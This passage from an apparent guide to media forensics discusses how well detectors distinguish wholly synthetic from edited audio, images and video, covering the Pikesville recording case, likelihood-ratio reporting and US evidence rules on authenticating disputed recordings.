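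A detector trained only on wholly synthetic clips had an error rate of 2.65% on such clips and 15.96% on partly synthetic ones, and it did worse as the synthetic share of the clip shrank. A detector trained on partly synthetic clips had error rates of 6.19% on partly synthetic clips and 5.38% on wholly synthetic ones, and its performance changed little with the synthetic share. Locating the synthetic segments was harder, with a segment-level error rate of 16.21% even when the training data marked which segments were fake.

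A "partial fake" verdict does not establish whether synthetic speech was added to a real recording or real speech to a synthetic one. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that an attacker with only a little of someone's real speech might generate most of a clip and insert the genuine pieces. In that case, some of the words are real, but no microphone recorded the supposed conversation.

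Detectors trained on PartialSpoof have not transferred well to newer edits. For *LlamaPartialSpoof*, Luong, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite part of what a speaker had said and used voice cloning to speak the new words. The best existing detector had an error rate of 24.49% on this collection, which also includes wholly fake recordings. *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization* (2026) reports a method for locating fake stretches that had an error rate of 2.52% on PartialSpoof, but that method and all competing methods did much worse on LlamaPartialSpoof.

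In *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used neural speech editing software, which generates a new word to fit the sound on either side of it. In one edited sentence, "Please ignore Stella", only "ignore" is synthetic. The software passes the whole sentence through a neural codec, so the researchers kept that output and made a second version by pasting the new word into the untouched original. The table shows one detector's equal error rates after different training.

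| Trained on | Tested on PartialSpoof | Tested on edits with the whole file through the codec | Tested on edits pasted into the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 2.55% | 12.95% | 23.72% |
| Edits with the whole file through the codec | 14.54% | 0.13% | 27.59% |
| Edits pasted into the original | 23.06% | 0.41% | 2.14% |
| PartialSpoof and pasted edits | 3.00% | 0.64% | 2.61% |

The detector in the second row learned to recognise the codec, which hardly helped when only one word had passed through it. The 2026 survey gives a likely reason for the failures in the top row. Detectors trained on spliced clips tend to rely on flaws at the joins, and words generated to fit their surroundings have far fewer of these flaws. The bottom row is more encouraging because a detector trained on both kinds handled both. But its test material came from the same editors as its training material,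 and a forger may use a different one.

The newest results clearly show the effect of length. Neural Defend's detector gives one verdict per file, and the next table shows how often it caught fakes, by how much of the clip was synthetic.

| Synthetic share of the clip | Caught in PartialEdit | Caught in LlamaPartialSpoof |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 10–25% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| 25–50% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
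| 50% or more | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| Whole clip | not included | 99.97% |

The detector labeled all 10,573 real clips in LlamaPartialSpoof "genuine", so an "AI-generated" verdict was strong evidence on that dataset, though all those clips were English readings. A "genuine" verdict was almost no evidence that a clip had no short edit, because the detector also gave it to 96% of the clips that were less than 10% synthetic. The missed fakes typically scored about 0.04 on a scale where 1 means fake, so their scores didn't mark them as doubtful either.

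The same detector caught between 31% and 37% of single-word edits pasted into the original recording, but 100% when the whole file had been through the codec. Selvarajan and colleagues conclude that it responds to the codec's traces across the file rather than to the edit. Similarly, the image detector Corvi2023 caught most inpainted pictures only when the background had also been re-rendered.

Scoring the recording in short windows helps only up to a point. A word lasting 0.4 seconds fills 1.3% of a 30-second clip and 20% of a two-second window, but the detector caught only about a quarter of the edits that filled 10% to 25% of a clip. Even shorter windows raise the word's share but give the detector less sound to analyze, and each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

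Codec processing can also make tools that mark altered words unreliable. In one PartialEdit experiment, a model trained to find edited words surrounded by untouched sound had an error rate of 3.57%. The rate rose to 47.14%, about the same as guessing, when the surrounding sound had also been through a codec. Adding codec-processed real speech to the training data as genuine examples reduced it to 5.30%. *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at how the type of edit affects this kind of marking.

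The PartialEdit experiments also left out deletions. Removing the word "not" can reverse a statement without adding any synthetic sound for a voice detector to find. The examiner then has to rely on the hum, the noise and the codec frames.

### The Pikesville recording

The Pikesville recording, in which the school's principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, shows how these findings can be hard to combine and can change as other people repeat them. Police charged the school's athletic director in April 2024. According to the charging document, as reported by Mahoning Matters, a University of Colorado professor and FBI contractor found traces of AI and human editing, and found that someone had added "background noises" for "realism". Police attributed the splicing Hany Farid found to "unknown software", NDTV reported.

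More detail came out at a January 2025 hearing on whether the expert evidence was admissible. The main witness was Catalin Grigoras, who teaches media forensics at the University of Colorado and is almost certainly the professor in the charging document. *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, by the lawyer Berman, quotes from Grigoras's report and describes the testimony. Berman worked from an audio record without an official transcript and used AI to help with the article, so the quotations from the report deserve more weight than the paraphrases.

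| Account | AI generation | Splicing or editing | Background noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado expert, in the charging document | Traces of AI-generated content | Human editing afterwards | Added for "realism" |
| Grigoras, in his report and testimony | No traces left by AI voice tools, but AI possible | Six major discontinuities | Added later, and different on either side of a break |
| Farid, in police and press accounts | Not confirmed | Several recordings spliced together | Not mentioned |
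| Baltimore County's police chief | AI generated the recording | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile because the charging document mentions traces of AI, but the expert reported finding none. In the passage Berman quotes, the signal "contains no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools", but the quotation ends mid-sentence and the rest may have qualified the claim. The police may also have summarised an early opinion too strongly, or Grigoras may have changed his mind. He testified that the added noise covered the small details that could have identified an AI tool or the editing method.

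Noise can make partly synthetic clips harder to detect. In one collection of such clips, Neural Defend's detector caught 83.2% of the clean ones but only 56.3% of those with both background noise and room echo.

Most of what Grigoras did find could come from either editing or synthesis. He noted that the voice spoke for 44 seconds without a breath, while an adult normally breathes every three to five seconds, or between nine and 15 times in that period. People breathe less often while talking, but 44 seconds is still far too long for ordinary speech. The missing breaths are strong evidence against one continuous recording of a person talking, but much weaker evidence of a cloned voice, since an editor joining real phrases could have removed them. The discontinuities and runs of zero samples are also ambiguous. Grigoras had seen similar ones in AI recordings, but he said that manual editing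 could also explain the breaks.

His best argument for AI was that building a whole speech by hand from real words would take a vast amount of recorded material and a lot of time. This makes cloning more likely but doesn't rule out manual editing, and the argument's strength depends on how much of the principal's speech was available. Grigoras concluded that the clip was inconsistent with an original recording, and that either AI followed by human editing or human editing alone could have produced it.

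The clip would be wholly synthetic if its phrases were cloned, and an edited recording if they were genuine, in which case the originals should exist somewhere. Grigoras had only one or two links to copies on the internet. He recommended getting the original file, which might still have had traces that posting it online destroyed, but nobody did. Finding an account with a voice-cloning service might also have settled the matter directly.

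Other evidence connected the athletic director to the clip but didn't show how it was made. Detectives linked his phone number to the email account that first sent the recording, according to Berman. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) reports an allegation that he used the school's network to access OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat. That suggests an interest in AI but isn't evidence that he cloned a voice.

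All the experts' findings support the claim that the clip was not authentic. Over time, though, the forensic account became less certain that AI was involved, while the public account became more certain. Michigan Public cautiously describes the joint view of Farid, the other analyst and FBI experts as "suspicious and unlikely to be authentic". The police chief went further at a press conference, saying that investigators had determined that AI generated the recording. By the time of the plea, Newsday was reporting that the experts themselves had concluded this, although Farid had declined to and Grigoras's report did not.

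The court found Grigoras's report admissible. When the defence argued that the state did not know whether AI or a person had made the clip, the judge called that a question for the jury and said it did not really matter. No jury decided the question, because the athletic director entered an Alford plea and received a four-month jail sentence.

### Four ways to falsify a video

A forger can falsify a video's pictures or its soundtrack. The four main methods are cutting or reordering real footage, replacing a face or just the lips, putting a new soundtrack on real pictures, and generating the whole video from a text description.

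Compressed video stores a complete picture, called a key frame, only now and then. For the frames in between, the file mostly stores motion vectors, which describe where each block of the picture has moved from, plus a correction for any remaining differences. SWGDE lists both motion vectors and breaks in compression patterns among the features to examine in imagery.

**Cut or reordered footage.** Suppose a camera writes a key frame every 30 frames, starting at frame 0. Someone removes frames 40 to 49 and saves the video with the same spacing. The old key frames are now at 0, 30, 50, 80 and 110, but the new ones are at 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120. From frame 50 onwards, the old key frames become ordinary frames. They are slightly harder to predict from their neighbours because they were first compressed differently, so the corrections tend to be larger at 50, 80 and 110. This pattern reveals the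 cut, much as out-of-step frames do in sound.

The pattern disappears if the forger removes a multiple of 30 frames, and it is harder to read if the camera varies the spacing. People and cars may also jump at the join, although a dropped frame in a security system looks similar. The hum in the soundtrack should break at the same moment. None of these signs suggests that a generative model made the recording.

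Software that replaces a face or lips finds the face in each frame, generates a new face or mouth and blends it in. The rest of the frame can keep its capture traces, so the examiner looks for a region around the face with different noise, sharpness or compression history. The replaced area may flicker from frame to frame or slide slightly against the head, especially when the person turns or a hand passes in front. Key frames are normally evenly spaced because the program usually writes a complete new video.

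A lip replacement changes an even smaller area, around the mouth, and normally accompanies false speech. The software shapes the mouth to fit the new sound, so the lip movements may be well timed. Sounds like "p", "b" and "m" are still worth checking because a speaker has to close the lips to make them.

When someone puts a new soundtrack on real video, the picture stream may be an exact copy of the original, because many programs can replace the sound without changing the frames. Tests of the pictures will then correctly find no editing, so the examiner has to test the sound separately and compare it with the pictures. Lips, footsteps and slamming doors should match what is heard, and the echo should suit the room. A constant delay is weak evidence, because playback and conversion often shift the sound by a few frames. A delay that changes suddenly partway through is much more suspicious.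 If the speaker is off camera, there may be no lips to check, and the examiner has to judge the sound as an audio file.

Video generated from text has no capture traces and no boundary between real and false areas. Its key frames are as regular as those of any newly saved file. The examiner looks for generator traces across whole frames and for movement that makes no physical sense, such as an object that changes shape while something passes in front of it. Some models also generate the sound, so lip movements that match the speech are not evidence that a camera recorded the scene. The examiner can also test geometry frame by frame, and having many frames helps because a scene that passes in one may fail in another.

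| Product | Frame structure | Compression | Motion | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut or reordered | Old key frames out of step after the cut | Two compressions, misaligned after the cut | May jump at the join | Sound often breaks at the same moment |
| Replaced face or lips | Usually regular | Face or mouth may differ from its surroundings | Face may flicker or slide | Usually matches; lip closures may be wrong |
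| New soundtrack | May be untouched | Sound and pictures have separate histories | Natural | Lips, echo or other sounds may not match |
| Generated from text | Regular | One history throughout | Objects may change or merge | May match if the model made both |

An editor can also run an entire piece of real footage through a generative model, for example to sharpen it. The model re-renders every frame, so the examiner faces the same problem as with a re-rendered photograph.

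### Face-swap detectors and generated video

Face-swapped videos and wholly generated ones call for different detectors, and there is little reason to expect a detector built for one to work on the other. Many face-swap detectors crop each frame to the face and look for signs of blending at its edge or flicker within it. A generated video of an explosion may contain no face, so such a detector has nothing to examine. If the video does show a face, the model generated it together with the neck, hair and background, so there is no blended edge to find. A "real" result from a face-swap detector therefore means only that nobody seems to have pasted in a face.

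A detector trained on wholly generated footage has the opposite difficulty, because it learns traces that cover the whole frame and every second. A face 200 pixels square covers about 2% of a frame in ordinary high-definition video. If someone replaced it for only three seconds of a one-minute clip, about a tenth of 1% of the video's pixels are new. Neural Defend's voice detector caught only 4% of clips when the synthetic share was below 10%, and the image detectors that respond to re-rendered backgrounds also failed on small patches. A video detector that scores the whole file would probably miss small edits too.

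Training one detector on both kinds can solve this, as it did for the voice detector trained on PartialSpoof and PartialEdit, but that detector learned only the methods in its training data. For a disputed video, it is safer to run a face-swap detector on the cropped face, a generated-video detector on full frames and a voice detector on the soundtrack, and to report each result only for the part tested. If a genuine video of a speech has one replaced word and the lips altered to match, all three detectors could miss the changes.

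## Weighing the findings and writing the opinion

After testing, an examiner may have a detector's flag, a gap in a sensor fingerprint, an odd shadow and a file with no metadata. Any of these can occur under more than one of the four propositions, so the examiner has to work out how strongly each finding favours one proposition over another.

The measure for this is the *likelihood ratio*. It is the probability of a finding $E$ if one proposition, $H_1$, is true, divided by its probability if another, $H_2$, is true:

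$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

A ratio of 10 means that the finding is ten times as probable under $H_1$ as under the alternative, and a ratio of 1 means that it doesn't help to choose between the two hypotheses.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a detector flags 90% of wholly synthetic images, 30% of edited photographs and 2% of unaltered photographs. A synthetic image is therefore 45 times as likely as an unaltered photograph to be flagged, but only three times as likely as an edited one.

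Suppose that before the test, the other evidence gives a 10% chance that the picture is synthetic, 30% that it is edited and 60% that it is unaltered. The probabilities after the flag come from multiplying each starting probability by the rate at which the test flags that kind of picture, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The examiner then compares the picture with a seized phone and finds the phone's sensor fingerprint over most of the frame. The table assumes that such a match occurs for most real photographs from the phone and, to allow for forged fingerprints, for 0.1% of synthetic images.

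| | Wholly synthetic | Edited | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a flag | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| The two multiplied | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| Probability after the flag | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Chance of a fingerprint match | 0.1% | 60% | 80% |
| Probability after the flag and the match | 0.1% | 85% | 15% |

Given the flag alone, synthesis and editing are equally probable. The match is 600 times as probable for an edited photograph as for a synthetic image, so it nearly rules out synthesis. Failing to find a match would be much weaker evidence, since that result is only 2.5 times as probable for a synthetic image as for an edited photograph. It would leave a 70% probability of synthesis and a 28% probability of editing.

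The lack of a flag from the detector is also weak evidence. In this example, it would raise the chance that the picture is unaltered from 60% to 73%. An examiner who reported the picture as authentic on that basis would be ignoring the 26% chance that it was edited.

Re-rendered photographs make the flag harder to interpret. If 10 of the 60 percentage points for an unaltered photograph go to a re-rendered one instead, and the detector flags 90% of those too (Corvi2023 flagged 91% in the real experiment), then synthetic, edited and re-rendered are equally probable after the flag, at 32% each. The ratio between synthetic and re-rendered is 1, so the flag does not help distinguish them, and the examiner has to look for evidence outside the file.

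The examiner should report the ratios of 45 and 3 but leave out the 47%, because it depends on starting probabilities that come from witnesses and other evidence the examiner may never see. If those probabilities had been 50% synthetic, 10% edited and 40% unaltered, the same flag would have put the probability of synthesis at 92%. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes the usual division of work, in which the examiner supplies the ratio and the court supplies the starting odds and decides how serious each kind of mistake would be.

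People often misread a ratio of 45 as meaning that the picture is 45 times as likely to be synthetic as unaltered. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example, an unaltered photograph was six times as probable as a synthetic one before the flag, so the picture is now 7.5 times as likely to be synthetic as unaltered. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which gives guidance for England and Wales, suggests a standard paragraph warning readers of reports against this mistake.

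### Why the examiner has to name both propositions

A single ratio for "synthetic or not" depends on an unstated assumption about how common edits are. In the example, "not synthetic" covers both edited and unaltered photographs, and the ratio for the flag is about 8. If edited photographs had a starting probability of 5% instead of 30%, with the difference going to unaltered ones, the ratio would be about 25, even though the detector is the same. The Regulator tells experts to take propositions in mutually exclusive pairs, which avoids the problem.

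A ratio also covers only the two hypotheses it compares. Forensic voice examiners normally compare a disputed recording with a known one and report a ratio for "same speaker" against "different speaker". In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practising Czech examiner assessed 20 recordings, some genuine and some with cloned speech, after being told to consider synthesis. The four genuine recordings had ratios between 3.1 and 388. Two recordings cloned entirely with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, had ratios within that range, at 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. The examiner also missed three of the four recordings in which ElevenLabs had produced one sentence out of four.

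The ratios were not wrong about who the voice sounded like, but a good clone sounds like its target, and neither proposition allowed for a machine-generated voice. Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the speaker's identity and the recording's origin as separate conclusions. Similarly, a sensor-fingerprint ratio for "this phone" against "another phone" does not show whether the recording was edited.

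### Opinion scales and the argument over numbers

American guides for image authentication use words instead of ratios. OSAC's 2021 draft gives four possible opinions on an image's content:

| Opinion | Meaning | Limit stated in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Support for no evidence of manipulation or alteration | The image appears consistent with its original structure, and its content is as expected | Not definitive evidence that the image is unaltered |
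| Inconclusive | Too little evidence, or the image is not good enough to examine | None |
| Support for evidence of alteration but not manipulation | Something has changed, but not so as to misrepresent | Not definitive evidence that nobody manipulated the image |
| Support for evidence of manipulation | Something has changed in a way that misrepresents | None |

A separate scale, for the image's source, is the one that suits a wholly synthetic picture. It runs from support that the image is authentic to support that it is inauthentic. Between these are "inconclusive" and the awkwardly worded "no support" that it is inauthentic, which means that the claimed source may be true.

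Both OSAC and SWGDE advise against giving a numerical probability without a proper scientific foundation or related research. This is reasonable, since a figure such as "95% certain" sounds like a measurement even if the examiner has measured nothing. SWGDE also calls the examination subjective, especially the part that deals with the scene, and warns examiners not to overstate results. OSAC asks examiners to report the features that do not support their opinion as well as those that do, while SWGDE's 2025 guide mentions only the supporting ones.

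European laboratories have moved towards likelihood ratios. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline for all forensic disciplines that accepts only a likelihood ratio as a way to assess the strength of findings. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the network hoped to bring this approach to nearly sixty laboratories, and the institute had used it throughout since 2010.

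ENFSI favors a ratio because a finding has value only relative to two competing accounts, and a ratio forces the examiner to consider both. OSAC's wording, "support for evidence of manipulation", omits the alternative. ENFSI also lets examiners assign probabilities from experience if they can justify them. It asks for these as numbers between 0 and 1, because words like "rare" are undefined, and suggests trying different numbers to see how much the ratio changes.

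ENFSI and SWGDE disagree mainly about numbers based on an examiner's experience rather than on research. For ENFSI, such a number makes a judgement easier to check if the experience is documented, whereas SWGDE would see it as overstating what the examiner knows. Neither group opposes numbers that come from good data. American DNA laboratories already use likelihood ratios, and their working group, SWGDAM, has its own verbal scale for them.

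The Regulator's 2026 guidance sensibly matches the precision of the expert's opinion to the evidence behind it. With good data, the expert gives a numerical ratio. With limited data that another expert can inspect, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". With experience alone, the expert uses only words, says that other experts may differ, and must not imply a number. The guidance limits the use of numbers for a reason close to SWGDE's, which is that jurors may read more precision into a number than the expert intended.

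| Ratio | ENFSI, support for the first proposition | Forensic Science Regulator, findings are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No more probable (up to about 3) |
| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Very much more probable |

On these scales, the invented flag gives moderate support for synthesis over an unaltered photograph, and weak support at best for synthesis over editing.

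### What researchers have validated

To convert a detector's score into a likelihood ratio, a laboratory needs scores from many files of known origin. If 60 of 1,000 synthetic images and 20 of 1,000 edited photographs score between 0.90 and 0.95, a disputed picture that scores in that range has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of synthetic origin. According to *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025), if such ratios are well calibrated, findings with a ratio of 20 should occur 20 times as often under the first proposition as under the second.

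Researchers summarise a system's performance with the log-likelihood-ratio cost. It penalises likelihood ratios that support the wrong proposition, most heavily when that support is strong. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. *Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* reports very good results, with a cost of 0.0128 after calibration and an equal error rate of 1.92%. But it considers only the propositions "real" and "deepfake", and its results come from a single dataset. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) found that differences between datasets make such costs hard to compare.

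Researchers have also calculated likelihood ratios from sensor fingerprints. *Score-based likelihood ratios for camera device identification* (2020) used 10,000 images from seven cameras, and *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods* covers video as well as photographs. Both address whether a particular camera took a picture. *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* similarly concerns whether a trace and a reference share a source.

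None of these studies tests edited photographs against wholly synthetic pictures, let alone all four propositions. The iPhone study describes a version of the cost measure for more than two classes, so the mathematics exists, but an image laboratory would have to collect the test files. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 400 studies and lists putting detectors into a framework for evaluating evidence as future work. SWGDE's caution about numbers therefore fits most authentication casework at present. ENFSI's practice of naming two propositions is worth adopting even when the opinion is given in words.

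An error rate is useful only if it was measured for the proposition in dispute. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) shows one way to do this. It compares each manipulated picture with a control that went through matching processing without the manipulation. Against these controls, a detector that reacts only to processing scores about 0.5, no better than guessing, even if it separates manipulated pictures from untouched ones well. Casework also needs such controls.

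Malinka and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sound. They say a laboratory should report a recording's origin as inconclusive, rather than rely on the detector's raw score, if it cannot get test recordings that represent the language, channel, compression and other conditions of the case.

### Findings that are not independent

Multiplying ratios, as in the invented example, is valid only if the findings are independent within each proposition. If two detectors tend to make mistakes on the same photographs, the second adds less evidence than its own error rate suggests.

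In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three open detectors on 2,000 pictures made with GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs from Flickr. One detector flagged 1,701 of the generated pictures and 336 photographs, a ratio of about 5. Another flagged 1,582 and 110, a ratio of about 14. Multiplying the two ratios gives 73, but the counts for images that both detectors flagged give a ratio of about 42. This is because both wrongly flagged 32 or 33 of the same photographs, when independent errors would have produced about 18.

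Agreement between detectors is still useful. In a smaller test on 400 of the pictures, Ali added the commercial detector Hive Moderation and OpenAI's check for the SynthID watermark. At least one of the five methods flagged 98% of the generated pictures and 28% of the photographs. At least two flagged 91.5% of the generated pictures and 2% of the photographs. The examiner should calculate the ratio from these joint counts, not by multiplying the separate ratios for each method. Ali did not compare requiring agreement between detectors with using one detector at a stricter threshold. The test also had no edited photographs, so its figures can't help decide between editing and synthesis.

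Hive Moderation caught 84% of the generated pictures in that test and flagged none of the 200 photographs. A false positive rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite, but Ali calculates that the true rate could be as high as 1.83%. A cautious examiner would therefore use a ratio of about 46 (84% divided by 1.83%).

When findings depend on one another in more complicated ways, a Bayesian network can represent the links and produce one combined ratio. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* (2025) recommends exploring this approach more widely in digital casework. When nobody can estimate the links, it is safer to report the strongest finding and describe the others without multiplying their ratios.

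### Knowing the answer someone wants

Many authentication findings have innocent explanations, so an examiner who expects a forgery can choose the incriminating one each time. SWGDE and OSAC recommend blind verification and limits on irrelevant information. The Regulator gives a suspect's previous convictions as an example of such information, and notes that a reviewer provides a better check without knowing the first examiner's opinion.

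ENFSI adds a pre-assessment step before testing, in which the examiner writes down the possible findings and how probable each would be under each proposition. For example, the examiner might note that a messaging app has shrunk the file, so the fingerprint would probably be missing from a genuine photograph too. That note makes it much harder to present the missing fingerprint later as a strong sign of synthesis. If the results are already known, ENFSI suggests having a colleague who hasn't seen them do the assessment.

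Examiners can also favour one verdict without outside pressure. In a listening test by Malinka and colleagues, two practising examiners heard the same Czech sentences. One accepted all 16 sentences from genuine recordings but identified only 4 of 16 from recordings cloned entirely with ElevenLabs. The other identified all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic, so that examiner gave a "synthetic" verdict only about 1.5 times as often for cloned speech as for genuine speech. Both reported low certainty for nearly all their errors, and the test was too small to show how common such differences are. A laboratory can check its own staff for such tendencies by giving them files of known origin, preferably mixed into ordinary casework.

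### Wording for each outcome

A report should state the two propositions, the findings for and against each, and what the tests could have missed. The Regulator warns against "consistent with" where only one side has given an account, because the findings may also be consistent with other accounts. It also distinguishes "I found none", which is a fact, from "none was present", which may be untrue. The following wording would suit common outcomes, with its strength adjusted to the evidence.

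| Outcome | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| No sign of editing | "The phone's sensor fingerprint is present across the frame. I found no sign of editing, but my tests can miss small changes, so I cannot say that the photograph is unaltered." |
| Altered, but the scene was captured | "The fingerprint is present in the background and missing around the placard. This is much more probable if someone changed that part of a photograph than if software made the whole picture." |
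| A model produced the pixels | "Generator traces cover the whole frame. They are about equally probable whether the model began with a photograph or with text, so they do not show whether a camera recorded the scene." |
| No evidence of capture | "I found no camera traces. The file is small and heavily compressed, which could have removed them from a genuine photograph, so their absence does not show that the scene was never recorded." |
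| Wholly synthetic | "The service's records contain this picture and the text prompt that produced it, with no uploaded image. This is very much more probable if software made the whole picture than if it reworked a photograph." |
| Inconclusive | "My findings are about equally probable under all four accounts. The original file or the phone might allow me to distinguish them." |

An opinion should report a detector's result with its error rates, for example: "The detector flagged this picture. In our tests on similar files, it flagged 90% of wholly synthetic images, 30% of edited photographs and 2% of unaltered ones." Readers can then see that editing remains a serious possibility, which they could not tell from "the detector gave a score of 0.97".

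*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) proposes a different pair of labels, "authentic" and "plausibly deniable". "Plausibly deniable" covers generated pictures and real ones that a generator can reproduce too easily. This avoids calling a genuine photograph fake, but the label could sound like an accusation in a report, where "inconclusive" with a reason would be clearer.

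An opinion can also be firm on one question and inconclusive on another, as Grigoras's was on the Pikesville recording.

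## Using the distinction in court and other disputes

A party who alleges that someone edited a recording accepts that a device recorded something and disputes only part of the recording. The allegation can usually be specific, for example that someone removed the word "not" or put a gun in a protester's hand. The other side can answer with the original file, the device, or a witness who was there.

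An edited recording can also keep much of its value as evidence. In *State v. Dale*, a 2011 Kansas attempted murder case, prosecutors offered a slowed-down patrol car video. According to Justia's *State v. Dale*, the state's Supreme Court allowed it because the jury already had the original and prosecutors were not using the slowed version to prove or disprove what the original contained. The video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk had also been slowed down, but the Kansas edit was harmless because everyone knew about it and could check it.

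When a party claims that a recording is wholly synthetic, they dispute all of it, so there is no agreed part to compare with the rest. Producing the original does little to settle the dispute, because a generated recording also has an original, the first file the software saved. The argument then tends to depend on surrounding facts, such as whether the place exists, who was there, and who had the file first.

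| Evidence | Answering an alleged edit | Answering an alleged invention |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Strong if it is clearly older and matches in the disputed part | Weak, since a generator's output can be copied early too |
| Device | May hold the original, and allows test recordings | Strong if the sensor fingerprint matches, weak if the phone merely stored the file |
| Witness to the event | Can confirm or deny the disputed detail, as far as memory allows | Can confirm that the event happened, but perhaps not that this file records it |
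| Surrounding facts | Seldom precise enough to settle one word or one object | Often the main evidence |

### US rules on authentication and duplicates

In US federal courts, the party offering a recording has to authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that party claims. Most states have a similar rule. The judge does not have to be convinced that the recording is genuine. If it is admitted, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

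The proof required therefore depends on what the proponent claims the evidence is. Someone who offers a picture as a photograph of a crash has to support the claim that a camera recorded the crash. If they instead offer it as an image the defendant posted online, they only have to connect it with the defendant, even if software generated the whole picture. Prosecutors in the Pikesville case, for instance, offered a recording that they said was fake.

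Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate evidence, including testimony from someone with knowledge, distinctive characteristics considered together with the circumstances, and proof that a process gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can instead certify that a copy matches the data on a device, normally by comparing hashes, but this establishes only the copy's integrity.

Separate rules cover copies. Rule 1002, often called the best-evidence rule, requires the original when a party wants to prove what a recording or photograph contains. For electronic data, Rule 1001 counts an accurate printout or screen display as an original. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate as readily as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair.

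These definitions are much looser than SWGDE's, under which a re-encoded audio copy is not an original. An Iowa trial court admitted an officer's body-camera recording of a store's surveillance video. A forensic examiner would call that a recapture, which lacks the store file's metadata and compression history. The defendant objected on authentication and best-evidence grounds. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because it thought no witness had properly authenticated the recording, but the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in *State of Iowa v. Terence Edward Manning Jr* (2025).

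A witness can make up for some of the information lost in copying. UNC School of Government's *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence Manuscript* (2026) describes *Clark v. Clark*, a 2021 North Carolina lawsuit over the end of a marriage. The wife authenticated a photograph of text messages on her husband's phone by testifying that she saw them there, took the picture herself and matched the phone number. Her testimony is good evidence that nobody altered the messages between the screen and the photograph, but weaker evidence of how they got onto the phone.

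Courts also differ on how much a proponent has to prove about edits. Under the test in *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal appeals decision, the proponent of a sound recording has to show, among other things, that nobody has made changes, additions or deletions. Iowa courts declined to adopt that test in 1978 and look instead at whether the recording is accurate and trustworthy.

The difference mattered in *State v. Talley*, where prosecutors offered a Snapchat recording and two enhanced versions of it, and the defendant objected that the enhanced versions were "altered". Midpage, a legal research service, reports that the trial court heard how the state had modified the first recording to make the others, then found sufficient foundation for all three. The state could not have shown that the enhanced versions were unchanged, because it had changed them deliberately. The Iowa test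 suits openly edited recordings better but gives less help to a party who suspects a secret edit.

### Alleged invention in Iowa and California

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026. The defence suggested that AI could have made the main video. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the video's digital history.

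The defendant argued that nobody could authenticate the video without having seen the events or knowing how someone recorded them. He also objected that it was a copy, and that modern AI can produce convincing fabrications. The court rejected both arguments. It held that distinctive characteristics and surrounding circumstances can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's detailed testimony was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. It rejected the objection to the copy because the defence had not raised a genuine question about authenticity. The defence lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

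A model working from a text description would be very unlikely to reproduce the woman's room and tattoo, so her testimony is good evidence against that kind of fabrication. A model that started from private photographs or a genuine video might reproduce both, so her recognition does little to exclude an edit. She also could not describe the event, because she was asleep. But the defence offered nothing to suggest that anyone had such photographs or video and used them, and the wording of Rule 1003 puts the burden of raising a question on the party who objects.

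In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California trial court in 2025 reached the opposite result and dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had submitted screenshots along with audio and video testimony, and the court suspected that AI had created or altered them. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that the court was suspicious partly because people in the videos spoke and moved their faces with little expression.

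Whether AI had created the testimony or altered it made little difference to the plaintiffs, because they had offered false evidence either way. The distinction would have mattered if they had denied that the evidence was false. Someone who says that a witness really spoke, but that software improved the picture, can produce the original recording, while someone accused of inventing a witness can bring the witness to court.

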